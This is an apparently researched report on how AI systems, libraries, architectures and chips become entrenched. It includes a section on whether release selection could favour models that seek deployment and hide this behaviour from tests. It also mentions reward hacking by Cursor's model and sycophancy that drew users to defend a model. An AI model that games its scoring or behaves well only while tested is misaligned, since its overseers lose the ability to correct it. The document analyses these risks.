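A coding agent's choice of library can influence later models. The agent's user accepts the code and publishes it, and a developer collects it to train another model. The published code also makes the library look more popular, so people write more guides and tools for it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of cycle for articles that a language model writes and a later version learns from.

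This cycle makes a popular library more dominant only if agents pick it at a higher rate than its share of existing code. If 60 percent of existing code uses library A and 40 percent uses B, an agent that picks A 60 percent of the time leaves the shares unchanged.

If the agent squares the odds, 1.5 to 1 in the training data becomes 2.25 to 1 in its choices, and it picks A 69 percent of the time. If half of each new training set comes from the previous set and half is code by the latest agent, A's share would rise from 60 percent to 65, 71, 78 and 85 percent over four generations. New libraries would be hurt most, because one with 5 percent of the code would get only 0.3 percent of the agent's choices, even if it were better than the alternatives.

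Figures on Python give some support to the idea that models amplify popularity. Python first became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, but the models used it in 90 to 97 percent of their answers to standard programming tasks. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they choose training data or fine-tune their models. If so, part of the amplification comes from those choices and would not necessarily grow with each generation of models.

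*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents proposed to real projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the 32 to 39 that each model used in the earlier test. The ten outside libraries they imported most often in Python included FastAPI but not Flask. The agents added a new library to a project's list of requirements in only 1.3 percent of the proposals.

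These agents mostly worked on established projects, where people had already chosen the main libraries. An agent that follows those choices can preserve a library's position without having any preference of its own. An agent's defaults probably matter much more in a new project, where the libraries it picks tend to stay because replacing them would mean rewriting the code.

OpenAI's own packages were among the most common additions to Python projects. Twist and Zhang don't separate the additions by agent, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI's Codex favours OpenAI's packages or whether many people were building products with OpenAI's models.

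*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which has not yet produced results. The researchers plan to tell two coding tools to use an outside library, without saying which one. They will count the choices as concentrated if, at a majority of decision points, one library is chosen more than half of the time and the same library is the top choice across both tools and two programming languages.

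Claude, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot account for more than 80 percent of coding agent adoption, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). This concentration makes their defaults more important. If all four overlook a good new library, it may struggle even though programmers can choose between agents. However, an AI developer can correct this much faster than it could retrain millions of programmers, for example by having its agent search for current alternatives before starting a project.

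### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o. Many users objected, and OpenAI soon let paying users choose GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and had preferred its conversational style.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their working routines around it and felt that OpenAI had wasted that effort. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't show how common such feelings were among all users.

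OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after it first tried to. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users chose the model each day, according to company figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it understates demand because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

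Users' demand for GPT-4o therefore prolonged its deployment, but only for a time, because OpenAI controlled the weights and could retire the model. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its users could have kept running it for as long as they were willing to pay for the machines. Bringing it back may also have kept some subscribers at OpenAI until they got used to GPT-5, in which case their attachment to the old model did more for OpenAI's business than for the model's continued deployment.

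GPT-4o could have won its defenders without wanting to survive. Training on users' reactions can make a model warmer and more flattering, which can lead users to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. That would be selection without intention, and it could keep a model in use even if the model harmed some of its defenders.

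### Agents that earn and spend

An agent that could keep what it earned might create a shorter version of the loop between revenue and computing power. It would use its earnings to buy compute, become more capable and earn more. A company can already do this on an agent's behalf, but here the agent would control some of the spending.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes markets in which AI agents pay one another for data, computing power and work. Suppose an AI travel agent hires a second agent to compare hotels, and the second agent pays a third for price data. If the payments reflect how much each agent contributed, useful agents can charge more and build a reputation that brings in further work. They might also be able to exchange the currency they earn for computing power. The paper warns that agents will start with unequal abilities, budgets and computing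 power, so these markets could widen inequality between the agents' users.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequal ability affects simulated bargaining. AI buyers and sellers negotiated over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The table compares deals that every pair completed. The baseline is negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model.

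| Weaker model | Extra paid when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Income lost when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

A weak seller received 9.5 percent less on average, but its profit could fall much further. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a 9.5 percent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen model and found that larger ones generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. This is evidence that capability increases earnings, though all these models are now old.

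Gains from better bargaining can disappear when everyone has a better agent. A buyer who would otherwise overpay by 2 percent, or $600, on a $30,000 car could justify paying up to that much for an agent that prevented it. If the seller then gets a better agent too, the price may return to where it started, while both sides pay for more compute. Tomašev and colleagues think agents might negotiate more and more often in search of better deals. This could increase demand for compute even if no agent gained a lasting advantage.

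An agent that reinvested its earnings would also face diminishing returns. Suppose it spends a fixed share of its profit on compute, and doubling its compute raises its profit by 20 percent. The loop strength is then about 0.26, so growth from an initial doubling of its compute would eventually level off at about 2.6 times the original amount. Running copies in new markets could work better, because a second copy might earn as much as the first until the copies competed for the same customers.

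Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agents the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, including computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would stop a successful agent from simply outbidding the others. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and make better use of what it buys.

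### What agents have earned so far

In simulations, agents can earn far more than they cost to run. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a model runs a roasting company for 90 days in a simulated coffee trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and cost $42 to run. GPT-6 Astra had higher sales but earned $14,369 and cost $116. The simulation valued unsold stock at the end at the lower of its cost and its recent market price, which removed most of the profit from trading goods back and forth at inflated prices.

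Subtracting the real running costs from the simulated profits means little, because the profits depend on how large the simulated company was. If it had been a thousandth of the size, Claude would have earned $16 in simulated dollars and still cost about $42 to run.

More computing power can also improve an agent's results. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which eleven models competed for the same 24 customers against the same three automated rivals. Profits ranged from $266 for GPT-5.4 with no extra reasoning to $2,976 for Claude Opus 4.6 at a very high level of reasoning. Excluding the unusually low GPT-5.4 result, the highest profit was only about three times the lowest. For some models, the amount of reasoning mattered more than which company made the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and cost about a fifth as much to run as Opus, so the most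 expensive model wasn't necessarily the best investment.

*Agentic Trading* (2026) calculates the cost of running a trading agent's model by multiplying the number of trading days by the decisions per day and the cost of each decision. An agent that makes 100 decisions a day at 5 cents each costs $1,250 over 250 trading days. To cover that cost, it must earn 12.5 percent a year on a $10,000 account but only 0.125 percent on $1 million, so an agent with a larger account can break even with much less skill.

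AI agents have done worse at running real businesses than simulated ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic then gave the shop newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and most of the weekly losses stopped. Because these changes came together, the improvement can't be attributed to the models alone.

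People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agent made bad decisions. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of this help or of running the models, so the shop's reported profits don't show that it could cover all its costs. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over another of the AI-run vending machines, they manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

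Andon Labs later gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop that rented for $7,500 a month, as described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If that loss includes the rent, the shop would have lost about $32,000 even without it. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

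Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described strong business in the first two weeks, but early sales don't show whether a café makes a profit. The agents in these experiments also depend on people to take on their risks. At the San Francisco shop, for example, Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

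Simulations give some support to part of the proposed loop, since more capable models and more reasoning led to higher earnings. The link from an agent's earnings to its own compute is still only a proposal. Researchers set the amount of reasoning in the simulated market, and Anthropic chose when to give its shopkeeper a newer model. If a business run by an agent becomes profitable, its owner will usually decide whether to spend the money on a better agent, a bigger shop or something else.

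### Whether selection could favour models that seek deployment

A developer usually makes many versions of a model and releases only a few. Any behaviour that improves a version's chances of release will be more common among released models than among all the versions tried. Some of these behaviours are useful, such as writing correct code. But a version might also behave well in tests because it understood that good results lead to deployment, and it could then behave differently once people relied on it.

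Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an AI system, 10 of which seek deployment in this way, and doing so makes a version 1.5 times as likely to be chosen for release. On average, about 14 percent of the released versions would seek deployment, compared with 10 percent of the original 100. This selection could happen even if the developer didn't know about the behaviour.

Such a tendency would build up over generations only if new models inherited it from old ones. They might, because developers reuse training methods and sometimes train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. But a company releases only a few major models a year, so selection between them is probably slow. Selection within training could be much faster, since training repeatedly strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Cursor's training cycle, for example, takes five hours.

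The strongest objection is that developers also select against models that seek influence. They test models before release, reject or retrain those that behave badly, and withdraw models that cause trouble. In the example, tests that caught just a third of the influence-seeking models would cancel those models' advantage, and catching 80 percent would reduce them to about 3 percent of released models.

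This objection is weaker if some seekers can behave normally under testing. Suppose half of them do, and the tests catch 95 percent of the open seekers but only 5 percent of the hidden ones. About 8 percent of the released models would then be seekers, down from the original 10 percent, but nearly all of them would be hidden ones. Developers would need other evidence to find them, such as records of how the models behave after release.

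There is good evidence that training can favour unintended behaviour. Cursor's model exploited loopholes in its scoring, and the chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions also picked up an unwanted habit. Neither case shows that a model was trying to get itself deployed, but a score based on continued use could presumably reward unintended behaviour too.

There is also evidence that developers act against such behaviour. Cursor closed the loopholes it found, and Anthropic has published research on how it reduced "agentic misalignment" (broadly, an AI agent acting against the interests of the people it works for). That research supports both sides to some extent, because Anthropic could reduce the behaviour only after it had appeared.

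Unlike a system seeking resources, the agents that ran shops gave them away, seemingly because they had been selected for being pleasant assistants. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made its shopkeeper too eager to please customers, and Luna's generosity to its staff also cost the shop money. This is weak evidence about future models, especially if developers begin to train agents for profit, but it shows that being popular with users and acquiring resources can require opposite habits.

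Commercial pressure can weaken a developer's selection against an unwanted trait, as it did with GPT-4o. Critics had called a version of the model too agreeable before OpenAI first withdrew it, but OpenAI brought it back when paying users complained. OpenAI eventually retired the model despite further protests, when very few people still used it. The decision might have been much harder if a tenth of its users had refused to switch.

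## How technical designs spread with the systems that use them

An architecture can spread through its own success even though nobody sells it. When a model does well, other researchers study its design, programmers write faster code for it, and chipmakers plan new chips around it. The next model with that design then costs less to build and run than one with an untried design, so developers choose the familiar design again. The best example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for machine translation in 2017.

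### Why the transformer suited parallel chips

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. For example, in "Maria rang the bank because it had charged her twice", attention can give "bank" a large weight when the model processes "it". A feed-forward layer then transforms each token separately.

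Almost all of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can do this for every token at once. Older recurrent networks had to process one token at a time and carry a summary forward, which left much of a parallel chip idle. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are very fast at matrix multiplication, so the transformer made far better use of them than recurrent networks did.

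The transformer's weakness is long text, because it compares every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and one ten times as long has about 50 million, a hundred times as many. The model also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one ordinary attention layer of a small model needs about 540 megabytes of cache for a text of 32,000 tokens.

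Programmers have spent years making these computations more efficient. The usual way to compute attention stores a full grid with an entry for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention, a program for GPUs, works through the grid in blocks and never stores all of it. Its third version reached 75 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlyWheel*. Anyone who trains a transformer with standard attention can use this code without repeating the work.

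| Kind of support | What it does for a transformer |
|---|---|
| Training code | Splits the model and its data across thousands of chips |
| Low-level code (kernels) | Runs attention and matrix multiplication near a chip's top speed |
| Serving software | Groups users' requests so that they share each read of the weights |
| Memory management | Stores KV caches and reuses them for requests that begin with the same text |
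| Chips | Give far more speed to matrix multiplication than to other operations |
| Staff skills | Help engineers choose settings and repair a failing run |

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that the available hardware and software often determine which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits them, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

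Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the 1980s, but by her account the field took about three decades to accept deep networks. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handled instructions mostly in sequence and couldn't move data fast enough to train networks with many layers. GPUs, designed for graphics and video games, happened to suit such networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Programming languages mattered too. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules, while most people working on neural networks had to write in lower-level languages such as C++.

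Hooker feared that specialised chips would make it harder for new ideas to succeed if they didn't suit existing hardware. She gave the example of capsule networks, an architecture meant to recognise objects from different angles. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because they relied on operations other than matrix multiplication. Chipmakers designed for models that already had customers, because a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it was used for more than three years.

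However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can help create a market for upcoming hardware by writing algorithms for it. This is easiest for a company like Google, which designs both chips and models. A university group with an unusual architecture has much less influence on what a chipmaker builds.

Hooker's worry that ever larger networks were becoming too expensive now looks mistaken. She cited GPT-3's estimated training cost of over $12 million, but companies now spend hundreds of times as much on training and research, and customers pay for the results. The transformer's success doesn't refute her main argument, though, because, as with the losing technology in Arthur's model, nobody knows how good the rejected architectures would be after the same investment. Hooker admits that this is hard to test.

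### When a better design costs more

Suppose a developer can train a transformer with its chips running at 60 percent of their peak speed. An alternative architecture reaches the same quality with 30 percent fewer operations, but its existing code runs the chips at only 30 percent of peak speed. Training the alternative on the same chips takes 1.4 times as long, because it requires 0.7 times as many operations and performs them at half the speed.

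| | Operations needed | Share of peak speed | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.0 | 60% | $100 million |
| Alternative with existing code | 0.7 | 30% | $140 million |
| Alternative at break-even | 0.7 | 42% | $100 million |
| Alternative with better code | 0.7 | 48% | $87.5 million |

If the better code costs $10 million to write, the developer more than recovers the money on its first run. A smaller developer whose training runs cost $20 million would save only $2.5 million each time and need four runs to recover the cost. Even the large developer might hesitate if there is an even chance that the alternative's advantage disappears in a bigger model, because the expected saving on the first run is then $6.25 million, less than the cost of the code. If the code will be public, every developer also has a reason to wait for someone else to write it.

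Low utilisation can be a software problem even when the hardware is suitable, so an architecture running at half speed may need better software more than a new chip. Bao and colleagues tested transformer attention on Google's v6e TPU, a chip built for neural networks. One leading program reached only 18 to 53 percent of the speed the hardware allowed, and Google's own reached 35 to 73 percent. FlyWheel, the replacement Bao and colleagues wrote, reached up to 81 percent on the same chips.

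### Alternatives at equal compute

The main alternatives to standard attention are linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba. They update a fixed-size summary with each token instead of storing every earlier key and value, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

In one widely used form of linear attention, Gated DeltaNet, the summary is a grid of numbers, *S*. For a token with key *k* and value *v*, the basic update is

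new *S* = *S* + β*k*ᵀ(*v* − *kS*).

The model looks up what *S* gives for the key, compares it with the new value, and stores a correction. For a key of length 1, if the lookup gives 3, the new value is 5 and β is 0.5, the stored value moves to 4. Gated DeltaNet also lets old information fade. One such layer needs about 1.1 megabytes in Merrill and colleagues' model, however long the text is. But a summary of fixed size can't hold every detail, so these models are poor at copying or recalling exact passages. Hybrids keep some attention layers to help with those tasks.

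Merrill and colleagues ran the most careful large comparison. They took Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet to make Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer training tokens to predict web text as well as Olmo 3, and 49 percent fewer to match it on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The two models are nearly the same size and trained at about the same speed, so the hybrid saved roughly as much compute as data.

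After both models went through the same further training, the hybrid kept its advantage on knowledge tests but scored 10.1 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 23.5 percent for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues had designed that training for Olmo 3 and expect a version adapted to the hybrid to help. If they are right, the hybrid's lower score reflects a lack of accumulated know-how about training such models. The hybrid could also be worse at long chains of reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

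Serving the hybrid was also difficult. A standard optimisation in the serving software introduced tiny numerical errors, which probably built up as the hybrid updated its summaries. With the optimisation turned off, the hybrid's answers were sound, but its speed fell from usually faster than the transformer to 0.5 to 0.9 times the transformer's speed. Its developers later recovered much of the lost speed by improving the software.

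Such a problem can cancel a large saving. Suppose a transformer costs $100 million to train and $100 million to serve over its life. A hybrid that needs 35 percent less compute to train costs $65 million, but if it runs at two-thirds of the transformer's speed, serving it costs $150 million. The total is $215 million, compared with $200 million for the transformer. Once better software lets the hybrid run as fast as the transformer, its total falls to $165 million.

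Other research gives hybrids mixed support. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of training error against compute and found that hybrids did consistently better than pure attention. With a large compute budget, seven linear layers for each attention layer worked well. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) reaches a less favourable result for tasks that chain several lookups, such as finding the employer of the sister of a book's author. On these tasks, even exponentially more linear layers add little to what the attention layers can do. This result is compatible with Merrill and colleagues' proof that hybrids can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, because the two results concern different tasks.

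These comparisons support Hooker's argument in one respect, since the alternatives that get a large, fair test are mostly those that already fit the chips. Linear attention, for example, became competitive partly because researchers reworked it to process tokens in chunks, which turns most of the work into matrix multiplication. Nobody has run a comparable test of capsule networks.

Diffusion language models start from masked or random text and refine many tokens at once, instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. Testing whether it is better would require training both kinds of model with the same compute and equally good code. But many text diffusion models use a transformer to do the refining, so their success might not displace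 transformers.

### What recent models use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their leading models' architectures, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects their specifications, and his *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) tracks new releases. All the 2026 models in the gallery keep at least some attention layers, and none is described as a diffusion model.

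Many developers now save compute with a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts in a layer and uses 16 for each token, plus two that are always active. Developers also reduce the compute that attention needs. Sliding-window attention covers only nearby text, while sparse attention is limited to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Kimi K3.1 Pro's sparse layers select at most 2,048 tokens, or 0.2 percent of a million-token text.

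| Model and developer | Attention layers | Linear or state-space layers | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | 64 | 0 | All |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 78, all sparse | 0 | 5.4% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 62, of which 46 see only nearby text | 0 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 16 | 48 | All |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 12 | 48 | 10% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 24, all sparse | 69 | 3.7% |

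Whether this replaces the transformer depends partly on how the term is defined. If a transformer must use attention in every layer, Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot have already largely moved away from it. But Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes how similar the leading models of 2024 and 2025 still look to GPT-2 from 2019, and wonders whether developers have mostly been refining the same basic design.

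Entrenchment is better measured by how much of the old support a new design can reuse. Hybrids reuse most of it, so they are better seen as modifications within one family. Olmo Hybrid, for example, kept Olmo 3's feed-forward layers, most of its training settings and the same kinds of chip, although it needed new low-level code and a different way of handling memory. Standard attention is fairly easy to replace in any particular layer, but it would be much harder to move away from large networks built from matrix multiplication.

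Developers can also reduce the risk of changing a design by doing it in stages. Moonshot tried its hybrid attention design in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights, before using it in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. For K3.1 Pro, it converted K3's 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention and continued training, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### How rivals copy designs

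A company that publishes a model's weights and code also shows rivals exactly how to build the same architecture. They can train their own weights for it, so they don't need to use or pay for the original model. The developers of Soofi S, a German-English model, reused the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained it on different data.

Companies that compete for the same customers now share many components. Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in February 2026, and Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot had adopted versions of it by November. Kimi Delta Attention, a linear layer that Moonshot invented and had already used in a smaller model, also spread. The South Korean company Upstage released a larger model that used it on July 22, five days before Moonshot released its own larger model, Kimi K3.

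A rival that copies a model's design still needs data, compute and a working training method to match the original, and developers often publish less about those. The exchange of designs can also be one-sided, because a company that keeps its own models secret can freely use what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish.

Still, a design can become entrenched in this way even if none of the companies using it does. If Z.ai lost all its customers to Tencent, sparse attention would be used just as much. Each company that adopts the design gives programmers another reason to optimise it, and the original developer can use those improvements too. For example, FlyWheel speeds up Gated DeltaNet by as much as 3.6 times on TPUs. Bao and colleagues tested it with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, but Alibaba's rivals could use the same code.

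### The cost of moving between chips

Software ties developers to particular chips as well as to architectures. Most AI programmers learned CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and much of the fastest code for transformers is written for Nvidia hardware.

Bao and colleagues show why such code can't simply move to a TPU. A TPU loads one grid of numbers into its matrix unit and streams the rows of another past it, so a program wastes time unless many rows use each grid before the next one loads. FlyWheel lets 256 rows share each load. TPUs are also relatively slow at the simpler arithmetic between matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-4 reduces this arithmetic on GPUs, but on a TPU the extra storage its method needed cancelled the saving. With a different method, FlyWheel computed attention up to 4.1 times as fast as one existing program. When Bao and colleagues used FlyWheel to serve the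 Qwen model, the system processed long prompts up to 1.56 times as fast. This gain was smaller because attention is only part of the work.

A large developer can support several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's named deals include about $400 billion to $425 billion for TPUs and about $250 billion for Nvidia chips. Smaller companies are also trying alternatives to Nvidia. Zyphra trained its ZAYA1-8B model on AMD chips, as Raschka notes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*.

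Using several kinds of chip makes an AI developer less dependent on Nvidia, but it can also make the transformer harder to replace. If writing good code for an architecture costs $10 million per kind of chip, an untried design needs $40 million of work before it runs well on all four kinds that Anthropic uses. The transformer already has that code. Makers of new chips will also want to run today's popular models first, because those are the models customers have.

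DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows how a developer can make it easier to switch chips. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released programming tools it had developed, with Huawei's support, for Huawei's Ascend chips. The tools' libraries keep the same programming interfaces as DeepSeek's Nvidia versions, so programmers can reuse much of their existing code, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek also promoted TileLang, a programming language that works with both Huawei and Nvidia chips and that DeepSeek calls simpler than CUDA, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

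DeepSeek reported that matrix multiplication reached 99.8 percent of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical speed under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). However, the TPU results show that attention can run slowly even on a chip that excels at matrix multiplication. DeepSeek also ran its tests on a trial hardware kit that isn't publicly available, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026).

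In December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash for large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend chips. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote 138 tokens a second, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. DeepSeek put the service's revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. These figures show that Huawei's chips can support a fast commercial service, though revenue alone doesn't show whether it is profitable.

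Other developers may find the move harder. The released software leaves out parts of a full service, including the KV cache system and load balancing between machines. TechRadar reports complaints that Huawei's underlying software is unstable and difficult to use, and notes that Huawei sends engineers to help large customers such as Baidu and Tencent adapt their code. There is less evidence about training. Huawei has said only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models.

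DeepSeek also had an unusual reason to switch chips, since American and Chinese restrictions make Nvidia's hard to get. Its success shows that a capable developer can move to other chips when it has to, but a company that can buy as many Nvidia chips as it wants may still decide that moving isn't worth the cost.

AI could reduce that cost by improving the low-level code, as Google's AlphaEvolve has done for Gemini. In the earlier example, if AI cut the cost of better code from $10 million to $1 million, the small developer would recover the money on its first run instead of its fourth.

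The saving might be larger for familiar designs than for new ones. Programmers have published a lot of code for transformers on Nvidia chips, so AI models have many examples to learn from, but they have few for an unusual architecture on a new chip. Coding agents also tend to choose established libraries unless told otherwise. A developer who wants an agent to explore other architectures may have to ask for them and give it enough compute to test them properly.

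## Whether particular systems have become entrenched

Few datasets record whether customers stay with an AI system when a better or cheaper rival arrives. Entrenchment would leave signs in sales and usage figures, but each of these signs can also have another cause.

| Sign of entrenchment | Other possible cause |
|---|---|
| The same product leads for years | It has stayed the best |
| A worse or dearer product keeps its customers | It is better in ways that tests don't measure |
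| Few customers switch | They have had no good reason to |
| New companies fail | Their products were poor |

A falling market share can make an entrenched system look easy to leave. Suppose a system has 80 of a market's 100 customers. The market then grows to 300 customers, and 70 of the 200 new ones choose that system. Its share falls from 80 to 50 percent, even if none of its first 80 customers could leave.

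### Model versions

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of which models businesses use. It draws on prices and daily use from the OpenRouter marketplace, and on records of how much each business customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and a third had a post at Amazon.

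On OpenRouter, popular models lost their positions within months. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens that month. The same ten had about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them came out. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the leaders early in the year and had a negligible share by the end. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4 soon after each release, until xAI's fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1 took it.

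*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, followed three model releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of competing models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking use from any other model. These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of a release from the effects of other events in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

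Developers rarely stop using an old model as soon as a new version comes out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had substantial use after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived, even though developers on OpenRouter can switch between them very easily. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may take more work than it seems, or that developers have built their applications around how one model behaves.

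Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found the same pattern among open-weight models that companies rent out online, using requests recorded by AI Ping, a Chinese service, in the last quarter of 2025. The older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together still received more requests than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B remained in use despite several later Qwen models. A version that has passed a company's own tests may be a safe choice even when a stronger one exists. But the data are a snapshot, so they don't show whether the same customers stayed or new ones chose the old versions. They also leave out closed models, which a company can withdraw, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

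A version of an AI system can keep some users for a long time, but it seldom stays in the lead. Consistent with this, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models.

### Companies that sell to businesses

The leading company on OpenRouter also changed during 2025. Anthropic handled half of all tokens early in the year, and Google handled just over 40 percent by midyear. From late August, xAI took share from both. DeepSeek's share peaked at 20 percent.

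Different companies also lead in different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration in each kind with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. Four equal companies give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored almost 8,000, about the same as a market split 89 to 11 between two companies. The index for all uses together was much lower because no company led in every use.

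OpenRouter's users, who can change models easily, are unusual in other ways too. They are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and account for only about 2 percent of the world's monthly token use, according to *AI Premium*, another analysis of OpenRouter's data.

Payment records cover a wider range of companies. The expense-management firm Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI company each month. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In April 2026, 34.4 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that in this industry "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of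 vendor stickiness".

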